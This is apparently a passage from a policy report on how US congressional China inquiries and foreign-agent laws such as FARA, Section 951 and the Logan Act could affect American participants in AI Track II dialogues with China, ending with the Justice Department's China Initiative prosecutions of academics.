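Moolenaar also told the association to preserve every related document. These requests are reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a group works for a foreign government. But he told the association to cut its ties with united front bodies and stop "serving as a pawn" before it had answered.

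An AI dialogue could receive almost the same letter, because it has Chinese partners with state ties, a list of participants, and records of briefings to American officials. If the professor had joined such a group's delegation, the second request would cover her conversation with Senate staff.

Thornton told Domino Theory that staff were working with lawyers to clear up the committee's "misunderstanding" of their work. Min Fan, the executive director, gave a similar reply. Neither addressed the Wuhan claim in the statements Domino Theory quoted.

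The association had run into trouble over its Chinese connections two years before Moolenaar requested its records. In February 2024, Jim Banks, then a member of the House, wrote to the attorney general about the association. That month, the mayor of Carmel, Indiana, declined to renew the city's membership after a *Washington Post* report about China's courtship of her predecessor.

### The trip for Columbia students

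Moolenaar had gone further with Columbia University in November 2025, when a student group there was promoting a January trip to China that CUSEF would pay for. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar to Columbia University* (2025), he calls CUSEF an instrument of the Party's political warfare. He urges Columbia to end any ties that it or its student groups have with CUSEF, and asks for a rigorous review of student groups' foreign funding.

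The committee's announcement does not allege that Columbia or the students broke a law. But the evidence about funding is stronger than in the Heartland China letter, because CUSEF was paying for the trip. An AI researcher whose Chinese hosts pay for the flight is in a similar position, though a university that invites a speaker to a conference is not necessarily doing united front work.

### Joint institutes and joint papers

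The House Select Committee on China has changed more at universities than at exchange groups. In July 2023 its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, and the chair of the House education committee, Virginia Foxx, opened an inquiry into an institute that the University of California, Berkeley, ran with Tsinghua University and the Shenzhen government (House Select Committee on China's *Gallagher, Foxx open investigation into UC Berkeley's Joint Institute* (2023)). In September 2024 Republican staff of the two committees published their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), which also covers institutes that Georgia Tech and the University of Pittsburgh ran with Chinese partners.

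By then Georgia Tech had decided to close its Shenzhen institute and cut back its work with Tianjin University, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Berkeley had begun to give up its share of the Tsinghua institute. Both universities had received requests for documents, and the staff also accused them of failing to report foreign money. The Education Department had opened no enforcement actions over such reporting in four years, so the universities were responding to Congress rather than to a regulator.

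The staff's best-known numbers come from a search for published papers that acknowledged Defense Department money and had at least one co-author at a Chinese institution. The staff found 8,829 such papers over about ten years, including 695 on AI and autonomy. Another 185 acknowledged money from intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of the Defense Department papers had co-authors in what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. The staff put the total for the whole federal government at more than 70,000.

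These figures are more useful as a measure of contact than of harm. A paper counts once whether the Chinese co-author designed the experiment or checked a table. A funding acknowledgement doesn't show which author the grant supported. The staff call all these collaborations "deeply troubling", but they checked only a small sample for direct military uses. Their wide definition of the defence base includes about 60 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps supervise, among them Tsinghua, Brookings' partner.

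Some of the collaborations are much harder to defend. The staff cite a study in which the Navy's criminal investigators examined about 5,000 papers that had Chinese collaborators and were funded by three American military research offices. About half involved China's defence base, and 85 of the collaborations were with the country's main nuclear weapons complex. A university should be able to explain why an American military grant supported work with a nuclear weapons laboratory.

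On 17 December 2025 the committee published another investigative report, which Moolenaar and Grassley cited in their letters to the FBI and NASA, according to LatestLY. In March 2026 Moolenaar alleged that recipients of National Science Foundation grants for protecting research had worked with scholars linked to the Chinese military (FDD, *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities*, 2026). Fox News reported that he has also questioned Dartmouth and other universities about scholarships from the Chinese government. In October he urged the University of New Haven to end its partnership with Xi'an University, according to the House Select Committee on China.

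Some of this pressure has become policy. In 2024 the staff recommended restricting federally funded researchers' work with blacklisted institutions. The House Select Committee on China reported that in July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced it would ban the use of its money for research with such institutions.

### The inquiry into Song-Chun Zhu

At least one inquiry has named an AI researcher, Song-Chun Zhu. He ran a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), moved to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In January 2024, Republican leaders of the Select Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked why federal agencies had given more than $30 million to projects he led. They relied on a *Newsweek* investigation, according to the Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C,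 China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams*.

Congressional investigators had reasons to ask about Zhu. He had joined a Chinese talent programme while receiving American grants, and the Office of Naval Research awarded $1.2 million in 2021 to a project he had once led. He had also compared the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb. He appears to be "Researcher 2" in *CCP on the Quad*, which says that people at his old UCLA laboratory were still writing papers with his Beijing institute.

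The National Science Foundation replied that it had learned of the risks near the end of Zhu's funding, and the Defense Department replied that the grants involved many researchers, according to *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024). UCLA told the committee that Zhu had received no outside research money through the university since November 2020. The committee's staff blamed a lack of legal limits on such collaboration, which suggests that much of what they objected to was legal.

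Zhu's case involved decades of grants, posts at Chinese universities and a permanent move, so it is weak evidence of the risk of attending a three-day meeting. His former colleagues had more reason to worry, because the committees also asked about people whom *Newsweek* had never mentioned. They wanted details of anyone at UCLA, or anyone funded by the two agencies, who lived in China or had ties to the Communist Party.

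### The security case and the reply

Moolenaar's committee describes united front work as a mix of engagement, influence and intelligence operations, carried out through organisations that can look like ordinary exchange groups. The case for scrutiny does not depend on finding a spy, since a visitor who has enjoyed several friendly trips may come to repeat Beijing's arguments sincerely, without being paid or told to. Some of the activity is also criminal. In his letter to Heartland China, Moolenaar cites a New York resident's guilty plea over a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan.

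People can also reveal information in conversation without meaning to. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, in which they draw out facts through ordinary talk, often without the speaker noticing. *CCP on the Quad* makes a related argument about research: scientists who work together pass on practical knowledge that never appears in the published paper. An American engineer could explain over dinner in Shanghai why a safety method failed and save a Chinese laboratory months of work.

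Chinese institutions are also less free to separate civilian and military work. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Party directs civilian research towards military needs, and more than 150 civilian universities hold security credentials for defence work. Access is unequal too. The staff cite a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China in which 26% had been refused access to archives and nearly one in ten had been questioned by the authorities.

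Hidden funding makes all this harder to judge. Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese telecoms company, secretly paid for research prizes awarded by Optica, an American scientific society. After a congressional inquiry, Optica said it would cut ties and return the money. The case is a good argument for letting committees ask where funding comes from.

Republicans emphasized this case at a House education committee hearing on 26 March 2026. Two months earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that foreign countries, mainly China, try to improperly influence federally funded scientists (Legis1). *Democrats Say Chinese Spying at Universities a 'Xenophobic Conspiracy Theory'* (Rodriguez, 2026), an account of the hearing from a conservative outlet, has a headline that overstates what most of the Democrats it quotes said.

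Domenico Grasso, the president of the University of Michigan, testified that the university had cut ties with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after talks with the committees. Months later, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with smuggling a potential agricultural weapon into the country. Elsa Johnson, a Stanford student, said a suspected Chinese agent had repeatedly harassed her and her family.

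The Democrats objected to how widely the suspicion had spread. Haley Stevens of Michigan warned against "xenophobic attacks on our students", and Summer Lee of Pennsylvania said Republicans would treat every international student and faculty member as a spy. Stevens and Lee had a stronger point than Frederica Wilson of Florida, who called the hearing a "xenophobic conspiracy theory". Wilson was too dismissive, given the criminal charges and Johnson's testimony, but a smuggling charge against two people is not evidence against thousands of others who share their nationality.

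Much of the committee's evidence has the same problem. In a 2025 letter to Michigan, Moolenaar, Walberg and Babin listed one accused researcher's joint papers, laboratory posts and place in a Chinese talent programme. These details matter more alongside an alleged smuggling attempt than they would alone. Many scientists have Chinese co-authors, and a joint paper doesn't show that Beijing directed the work or that it harmed the United States. Counting papers also leaves out anything the Americans learned from the collaboration.

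The Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents scholars affected by these inquiries, has asked for clear rules and due process in place of "unjust suspicion" (AASF). John C. Yang, an adviser to the forum, made this argument in June when he testified at a Select Committee hearing on espionage and influence.

Both sides are partly right, but the concern about influence applies to AI dialogues better than the concern about military research. Most of the evidence about military research involves years of laboratory work, which a short policy meeting doesn't resemble, whereas dialogue participants do go home and brief officials. If a Chinese partner has state ties, it is therefore fair to ask who paid, who chose the delegates and who set the agenda, but the ties alone don't establish the answers.

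### AI dialogues and the next Congress

As of early December 2026, no congressional inquiry is publicly known to have named an AI Track II dialogue. The Select Committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security opened a joint AI investigation on 29 April, the same day as the Sanders panel, but it concerned American use of Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). Moolenaar's later letters dealt with other subjects, including clinical drug trials and a payments company. The absence of a known inquiry is reassuring but not conclusive, because House rules do not require committees to announce their subpoenas, and a private request may never become public.

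The House re-established the Select Committee on China only for the current Congress, and Democrats, who won the House in November, will decide in January whether to renew it. Moolenaar has asked them to, citing competition over AI among other reasons (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Gregory Meeks, who led the September letter calling for AI diplomacy, wants to put the committee under the Foreign Affairs Committee, which he is likely to chair, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026).

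Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, want to keep the committee but change its purpose. They argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* that it should look for realistic ways to cooperate with China on problems such as AI. They also praise some of its past investigations, so a Democratic chair might still investigate universities.

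Democrats will gain the power to subpoena records and testimony, and NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reports that they plan to use it to investigate the Trump administration. Moolenaar will lose his chairmanship, but he can still write public letters and ask groups to preserve documents for a later inquiry. Covington advises companies to take such letters seriously even from the minority party. Control of the House could change again in two years, so an exchange group that receives such a letter has good reason to keep its records.

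## When talking with Chinese counterparts makes someone a foreign agent

In his letter to the Heartland China Association, Moolenaar relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). People who register under the act must disclose whom they work for, what they do and what they are paid, but it does not forbid anyone to speak for a foreign government. Congress passed it in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War, hoping that the "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. But the wording is broad enough that a scientist returning from Shanghai might reasonably wonder whether it covers her.

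### The four parts of the test

Under the text in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, a person has to register if all of the following are true:

1. There is a foreign principal. The term covers foreign governments and parties, but also organisations based abroad and almost any "person outside of the United States" (22 U.S.C. 611(b)).
2. The person acts for that principal, either as its agent, representative, employee or servant, or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of it (611(c)).
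3. The person does one of several listed things within the United States. These include political activities, publicity work, raising or handing out money, and representing the principal's interests before US officials.
4. No exemption in section 613 applies.

The Chinese partner in an AI dialogue is always a foreign principal. The term also covers ordinary foreign businesses, such as a bakery in Lyon, and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

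American participants often meet the third condition too. "Political activities" means anything a person does with the intention or belief that it will "in any way influence" an American official or any section of the public on domestic or foreign policy. Telling Senate staff that the United States should agree on safety tests with China would count, and so would a newspaper column making the same argument. A speech in Shanghai generally wouldn't, because the act covers conduct within the United States. For most participants, then, being a foreign agent depends on whether they were acting for the Chinese side.

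Foreign money does not by itself make someone a foreign agent. The Foreign Agents Registration Act mentions funding mainly to deal with go-betweens. Someone can be an agent by acting at the request of a person whose activities a foreign principal pays for "in whole or in major part". If Beijing secretly paid for most of an American think tank's work, a scholar who lobbied Congress at the think tank's request might have to register.

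Payment is still evidence of a relationship, and the Justice Department sometimes gives it great weight. In 2019 the department advised an American diaspora group to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). No foreign government directed the group, but one provided 30 to 50% of its funding. *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* summarises the department's advice. It comes from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has civil-liberties concerns about the act.

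### What counts as a request

Read literally, "request" would cover a Chinese scholar's remark over dinner, "Please tell people in Washington that we're serious about this." The law firm Covington warns in *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) that the word seems to reach well beyond ordinary agency law, and that the one court decision on it gives little practical help.

A federal appeals court in New York made that decision in 1982, in a case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, an American fundraising group. The judges placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea". The Justice Department's *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, guidance from May 2020, builds on that phrase. Officials are to ask whether someone is stating their own views or acting as the "agent or alter ego" of the foreign principal. They consider:

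- whether the principal picked out a particular person or small group to act;
- how specific the requested action was;
- whether the principal offered a benefit, including one in kind, or applied pressure;
- whether the person had their own reasons to act and believed in the position;
- whether the two sides had a continuing relationship, with repeated meetings, coordination, feedback or a written agreement.

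Under the guidance, an American who hears a Chinese argument, finds it convincing and repeats it in Washington does not become an agent for that reason alone. Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, did count as an agent. He may sincerely have wanted better relations with Libya, but he accepted a loan of about $200,000 from its government and repeatedly lobbied American officials.

A delegate who shares the Chinese government's opinion of export controls isn't a foreign agent unless the delegate is acting at a foreign principal's request or under its control. This requirement rebuts much of the political criticism of AI dialogues.

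The department's advisory opinions on whether planned activities would require registration are less reassuring. In December 2023 the department considered an American non-profit that worked on atrocity crimes. The group had discussed training a foreign government's officials and giving them information, unpaid and at its own discretion. It also planned to send information to the State and Treasury Departments. The department told the group to register, and called it "irrelevant" that the foreign government would not direct those submissions, because the group had already agreed to help that government. By that reasoning, an American who makes a minor promise to a Chinese partner could have to register for independent advocacy on a related subject.

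Seven months earlier, the department had reached the opposite result for a non-profit that planned to send retired American officers to lecture a foreign government's officials and to lobby Congress on that country's security. That group acted on its "own initiative". The difference suggests that the department gives more weight to who proposed the work, and what the parties agreed to, than to who benefits. An advisory opinion is limited to its own facts and does not bind a court, but it shows how the officials who enforce the act interpret it.

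### The academic exemption

Section 613(e) exempts anyone who engages only in "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" or the fine arts, so scientists might expect it to protect them. Many universities and think tanks rely on it, according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022).

The Foreign Agents Registration Act's exemption for academic and scientific work is of little use for a policy dialogue. Under a Justice Department regulation, 28 C.F.R. 5.304(d), it does not cover someone who engages in political activities for or in the interests of the foreign principal. Anyone claiming an exemption must also show that it applies.

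On 12 June 2023, the department applied the regulation strictly to an American non-profit that taught a foreign language. The non-profit planned to take money for cultural projects from a foreign association, which was itself funded by a foreign government. The contract required the non-profit to link historical topics to current issues. By ICNL's account, the department decided that this made the projects political, so the non-profit lost the exemption and had to register. By the same reasoning, a joint statement asking governments to adopt red lines for AI would almost certainly count as political.

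In January 2022 the department also told a foreign university's vice president for government relations to register. The university got no money from its government, but the job included dealing with American officials. In October 2021 the department told an exchange charity to register. A foreign government had founded the charity to increase goodwill towards the country. Much of the charity's work could have qualified as academic, but some of it aimed to influence American opinion.

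Some work still qualifies for the exemption. In July 2023 the Justice Department (2023) accepted that someone could manage invitations and distribute materials for a foreign religious organisation's events, including a private dinner for academics, without registering. The organisation had said it did not advocate policy positions, and the department added that the exemption would no longer apply if the work became political. An American who handled invitations for a Chinese university's purely technical workshop on testing AI models would have a similar case.

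The regulation may be open to challenge. Pavla Ovtchinnikova and a co-author point out that the ban on political activity does not appear in the statute. They think the more logical reading is that Congress meant to exempt political activities carried out for genuine academic or scientific purposes, since people whose activities don't require registration need no exemption. Their argument is serious, and since 2024 courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But the exemption has some use even on the department's reading. It covered the organiser of the religious events, who would otherwise have been a "publicity agent" for distributing the materials. A scientist who relied on Ovtchinnikova's reading would risk having to defend it in court.

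### The professor's trip, one fact at a time

The professor who went to Shanghai probably doesn't have to register, because her hosts paid her to attend a meeting in China and, on the facts so far, asked her to do nothing in the United States. The Chinese university is a foreign principal, though, and briefing Senate staff on the joint statement is a political activity if she hopes to influence them. That would also make the academic exemption doubtful.

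The nearest precedent is an opinion from August 2024. A journalist who had retired from the US government or military asked about attending a conference abroad, with a foreign government paying for flights, hotels and meals. The Justice Department (2024) said the journalist did not need to register, provided they came back "without obligation" to that government. The match isn't exact, because the journalist had no plans to brief Congress, but the reasoning still helps the professor. It depended on the lack of any request or direction, not on who paid for the flight.

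Suppose a Chinese host drafts an American participant's talking points. If she uses them only in the Shanghai sessions, she has done nothing for the host inside the United States. If the host writes them for her meeting in the Senate and she delivers them there, she probably has to register as a foreign agent, because a foreign principal has paid for her trip and given her specific words for a specific occasion. If the host instead gives every participant the same background paper and she later cites it because she finds it convincing, the guidance treats that as persuasion, although the e-mails might look suspicious to an investigator.

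Suppose the host writes nothing but asks her to brief senators, and she agrees. She would probably have to register in this case too, even if every word is her own. In another opinion, the Justice Department told someone who was setting up meetings for a foreign politician, and planned to approach members of Congress, that the work required registration because the politician had requested it, even though the two shared an ideology. The professor would have a much better defence if Senate staff had invited her before the trip, since she could show that the briefing would have happened anyway. She would also be safer if the host had said only that he hoped Americans would listen, because that is closer to a plea than to a request.

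A joint statement is harder to judge if its signatories promise to promote its recommendations to their own governments. By signing, the professor agrees with foreign principals to act in Washington, so the department could use its 2023 reasoning about the atrocity-crimes group against her. A court might well rule that scientists who make the same promise to each other are not acting as anyone's alter ego, but that is not certain enough to rely on.

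Having an American foundation pay the $4,000 would remove one sign that she is the Chinese university's agent, but she might still have to register if the university asked her to lobby senators and she did.

### The American organiser's position

Organisers face more legal risk than their guests. In October 2024 the Justice Department (2024) considered an American non-profit that wanted to co-host a conference abroad with a foreign research institute. No foreign government or party controlled the institute. The two groups planned to set the agenda together. The institute would find the venue and invite the foreign speakers, while the Americans would invite policymakers, journalists and other guests from the United States and pay many of their expenses.

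The American group said it had the final say and was not taking orders, but the department told it to register anyway. The draft agreement required the group to pay for American policymakers and media to travel, which the department considered handing out money in the United States in the interest of a foreign principal. The department also said the exemption for work "not serving predominantly a foreign interest" would not apply, because the conference would advance the institute's interests and give foreign political speakers a platform.

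If the institute were a Chinese university, this arrangement would look a lot like a Track II dialogue. The opinion's reasoning is weak, since almost any contract between equal partners obliges each to do something that benefits the other. A dialogue might also differ in two ways. The draft agreement, as the department quoted it, described the relationship as one of principal and agent, and many dialogue delegates are scientists or retired officials rather than policymakers. Still, an American convenor that has signed an agreement with a Chinese partner to bring an American delegation to Beijing has good reason to read this opinion before the next round.

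### Penalties and the cost of registering

Wilfully breaking the act can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though general federal sentencing law allows a larger fine. Lesser offences, such as failing to label material distributed for a foreign principal, carry up to six months in prison. A non-citizen convicted under the act can also face removal from the country. The wilfulness requirement protects a professor who honestly believed she was acting for herself, because prosecutors must show more than a mistake about a confusing law.

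The attorney general can also ask a court to order someone to register, but that power is of limited use after a short trip. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not make the casino owner Steve Wynn register for alleged lobbying on China's behalf, because the relationship had ended years before. Some members of Congress want to allow retroactive registration, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congressional Spotlight On FARA* (2026).

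Registering as a precaution has drawbacks too. An agent must file a sworn public statement within ten days, update it every six months, disclose payments and agreements, and keep records for three years after the work ends. An agent who testifies before a congressional committee on the principal's behalf must give the committee a copy of the latest statement. The paperwork would probably bother a scientist less than being listed as a Chinese university's agent on a public register that her employer and any critic in Congress could read.

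### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that works on AI safety, should register under FARA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The case concerned Britain, one of America's closest allies, and did not involve talks with China.

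Cruz argued that the Centre was a foreign organisation trying to shape American AI policy. It was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had also responded to US agencies' requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and, he wrote, lobbied policymakers in Washington. He called its American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and noted that its leaders were based in Britain. In a footnote, he rejected the academic exemption, citing the June 2023 opinion about language courses.

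Cruz's argument needs a request or instruction from the British government, but he identified none, and the conference and some research collaborations do not prove one. He also called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", a phrase that does not appear in the act and confuses the two parties. The Centre is a foreign principal because it is foreign, but the act requires agents to register. Cruz shortened the statute's passage on funding so that it seemed to cover any organisation with foreign financing, when the full text covers people who act at such an organisation's request. He did not allege that the British government financed the Centre.

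A stronger version of his complaint would rely on the act's express coverage of employees of a foreign principal. A member of the Centre's British staff who lobbied in Washington for the Centre could fall within the act. Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), reads the letter as a claim that foreign interests direct the American branch, which, if true, would make the branch an agent too.

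The Centre might then rely on the exemption for work that doesn't mainly serve a foreign interest. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions*, the Justice Department used to apply it whenever no foreign government or party directed the work or was meant to benefit. The firm says the department's 2024 opinions departed from that approach, which would make the Centre's position less certain.

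A spokesperson for the Centre called it "a strictly independent organisation" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December, including any correspondence between the department and the Centre about registration. ICNL, which keeps a list of such letters, records no outcome.

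The letter is weak as a legal argument, but it shows that a conference with a British government institute was enough for a senator to raise the question. An American group that meets with Tsinghua every year would be an easier target, and it would have to defend contact with a rival instead of an ally.

### How often Congress asks

ICNL's list, *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, has 39 entries for letters from members of Congress since January 2018, plus two investigations by the House Natural Resources Committee. In most of the letters, the members ask the Justice Department to investigate someone or explain why it hasn't. About two-thirds involve China in some way. Eight entries name Neville Roy Singham, the businessman in Shanghai whose network also appears in Cotton's letter about data centres.

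The targets of the letters include environmental groups, Chinese student associations, Al Jazeera, a Saudi-backed golf league and former officials. Republicans wrote most of the letters, but Democrats including Chuck Schumer and Robert Menendez wrote some. The same committee investigated environmental groups twice, and its first investigation ended in 2019 when Democrats took over.

The Brookings Institution is the American host of the longest-running AI channel with China, its talks with Tsinghua University. In August 2022, Senator Chuck Grassley and three colleagues asked why the Justice Department had not required Brookings to register as a foreign agent over money from the government of Qatar for its centre in Doha. That funding has no connection with the Tsinghua talks, but a think tank that has already faced questions about one foreign government can expect critics to raise them again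 when it works with another.

These letters are weak evidence that anyone has broken the law. A senator can write one after reading a news story, and the list seldom records what the department did next. They can still harm their targets, because the label "unregistered foreign agent" is easy to repeat and rebutting it requires a long explanation.

Congress could also change the test for who must register. *Congressional Spotlight On FARA* describes a bill, the FRONT Act, that would make certain tax-exempt organisations register if they receive funds from a "foreign country of concern", even without proof that they acted at a foreign party's request. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse, though members can reintroduce them.

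### Section 951 and the Logan Act

Two other laws come up when people discuss private contact with foreign governments. Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. The Logan Act, passed in 1799, targets citizens who deal with foreign governments without authority.

| | FARA | Section 951 | Logan Act |
|---|---|---|---|
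| Foreign party | Any government, party, organisation or person abroad | A government or its officials | A government, its officers or its agents |
| Conduct | Political and related work in the United States | Any act in the United States as the government's agent | Unauthorised contact meant to influence that government in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures |
| How to comply | Register, unless exempt | Notify the attorney general | Have authority from the US government |
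| Maximum prison term | Five years | Ten years | Three years |
| Use | Few criminal cases | Regular, usually over spying or covert work | Two known indictments, no convictions |

Section 951 is narrower than FARA in that it requires an agreement to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, and a request alone is not enough. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that acting in parallel with a foreign government, or sharing its goal, does not amount to such an agreement. Section 951 is harsher than FARA in other respects, because it has no academic exemption, it covers nonpolitical conduct, and appeals courts have held that prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant knew about the duty to notify.

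Most foreign-agent cases do not resemble a scientific meeting. They generally involve espionage-like or clandestine behaviour, information gathering, or buying technology for a foreign government, according to Wiley Rein's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. In November 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. He is also charged with stalking and identity-document fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

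Section 951 can be used against political activists as well as spies. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four people, including the chairman of the African People's Socialist Party, for conspiring to act as Russian agents. The jury had acquitted the defendants of actually being unregistered agents, and they received probation and community service. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), from The Militant, a socialist weekly that opposes the prosecution, describes it as a FARA case, but the charges came under Section 951.

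The professor is far from being a foreign agent as long as nobody in the Chinese government directs her. That would change if an official at the Shanghai meeting asked her to find out what the Senate planned to do about chip exports, and she agreed.

The Logan Act concerns messages going the other way, from an American to a foreign government. Its wording may cover Track II talks, since delegates hope to influence Beijing and some of what they discuss, such as export controls, is in dispute between the two countries. But prosecutors have brought only two known cases, in 1803 and 1852, and neither ended in a conviction. In 1964, a federal judge suggested that the act was probably too vague to be constitutional. Delegates who tell officials about their plans, as many do, could also argue that the government approved of the contact.

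It is mostly politicians who invoke the Logan Act. In 2018, Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Secretary of State, cited both the Logan Act and FARA when he asked the Justice Department to look into former Secretary of State John Kerry's private meetings with Iran's foreign minister. The department never charged Kerry.

### Enforcement since February 2025

The Justice Department brought only seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015, according to its inspector general. Prosecutors became much more active after 2016. But on 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to limit criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", according to a memo quoted in Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). They were to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also closed the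 FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had produced many of the investigations.

The memo made prosecution less likely but did not narrow the act. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes recent opinions in which the department kept trying to narrow key exemptions. But in June 2025 the department excused an American non-profit from registering even though a foreign organisation could replace its board, because the group's work advanced its own aims and dealt entirely with harm inside the United States.

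The department also proposed new FARA regulations in January 2025, just before the change of administration. They would require officials to weigh all the circumstances when deciding whether work mainly serves a foreign interest, which could make it harder to predict whether that exemption applies. The proposal has no force unless the department adopts a final rule, so anyone who relies on the exemption would need to check whether it has done so.

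On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded people that they could face civil and criminal penalties under both laws. It mentioned covert funding, false affiliations and undisclosed agents who "illegally influence public debate". *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) treats the announcement as unusual. The law firm Wiley Rein thought it might signal more cases, after a year with relatively few.

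Four weeks later, prosecutors instead halted the FARA case that American think-tank staff had most reason to follow. Sue Mi Terry, a Korea specialist and former CIA analyst, was charged in July 2024 with acting as an unregistered agent of South Korea. Prosecutors accused her of sharing nonpublic information, helping South Korean officials meet American ones, and promoting Seoul's positions in the media in return for luxury gifts. On 13 October 2026, weeks before her trial, they agreed to suspend the case for a year and then drop it if she stays out of legal trouble, according to ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026). The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) reports that she must also accept limits on her travel and contacts.

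Terry admitted no wrongdoing, but she signed a statement of facts. She had given a South Korean intelligence officer her notes from an off-the-record meeting with Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and had accepted about $9,245 worth of designer handbags and coats from the intelligence service. Her lawyer said her contacts with South Korean officials were part of her work as a specialist and served American interests.

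The gifts and the intelligence officers set Terry apart from nearly everyone in an AI dialogue. The notes are more relevant to them, because people who attend closed meetings in Washington and then see foreign counterparts are bound to talk about what they heard. If the professor e-mailed her hosts an account of what Senate staff had told her, a prosecutor could compare that e-mail to the notes. Prosecutors did not explain why they suspended Terry's case, so nobody can treat the suspension as a ruling that such conduct is lawful. By then, she had spent more than two years under indictment.

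A later attorney general can withdraw the policy in Bondi's memo, and the memo gives a defendant no rights in court. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, so a delegate who goes to Beijing this winter also has to consider how the next administration might interpret FARA.

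## The China Initiative: prosecutions of academics and what remains of them

Prosecutors who charge American academics over ties to China have seldom used the foreign-agent laws. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, they mostly accused professors of hiding Chinese jobs, grants and bank accounts. Several of the best-known cases failed, but the laws prosecutors used are still in force. About a hundred scientists also lost their jobs without a trial because of parallel inquiries by the National Institutes of Health.

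### What the programme was for

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. The Trump administration had published two reports that year on how China obtained foreign technology, and a Department of Justice fact sheet cites both as background. The first goal listed was to find important trade-secret cases and give investigators the resources to finish them. Other goals concerned telecoms supply chains, foreign investment and people who advanced China's political agenda without registering under FARA.

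One of the department's goals was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China had drawn into passing on technology. From the outside, these researchers look much like any others who work with Chinese colleagues.

The Justice Department had grounds for concentrating on China. According to department figures cited in *More than 90 percent of US economic espionage prosecutions involve China* (2020), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, more than 90% of the department's economic espionage cases between 2011 and 2018 involved China. More than two-thirds of its trade-secret cases also had a connection to China.

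Economic espionage is hard to prove against a professor. Prosecutors must show that someone stole or tried to steal a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Most university scientists intend to publish their results, so their research often involves no trade secrets.

An investigator who found no stolen secret could still compare a professor's ties to China with what the professor had told the university and funding agencies. An omission could support a charge of making a false statement, punishable by up to five years in prison. If grant money was involved, prosecutors could add wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to get money or property by deception, which carries up to 20 years. Unreported Chinese pay could lead to tax charges. None of these offences requires proof that anything valuable went to China, though prosecutors argued that the omissions did harm because an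 agency can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about.

Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil-liberties lawyers, argue that the government was treating employment and administrative matters as crimes. They trace weak cases back to 2015, when prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese American physicist, with wire fraud for allegedly sharing the design of a device called a pocket heater. The government had misunderstood the technology and dropped the case after other scientists explained that Xi's e-mails were about something else.

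### How many people it charged

The Justice Department listed example cases on a web page but never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the best count comes from journalists. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that they found 77 cases against 148 people. The law review article *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu 2024) gives the same number of defendants. About 88% of them were of Chinese heritage.

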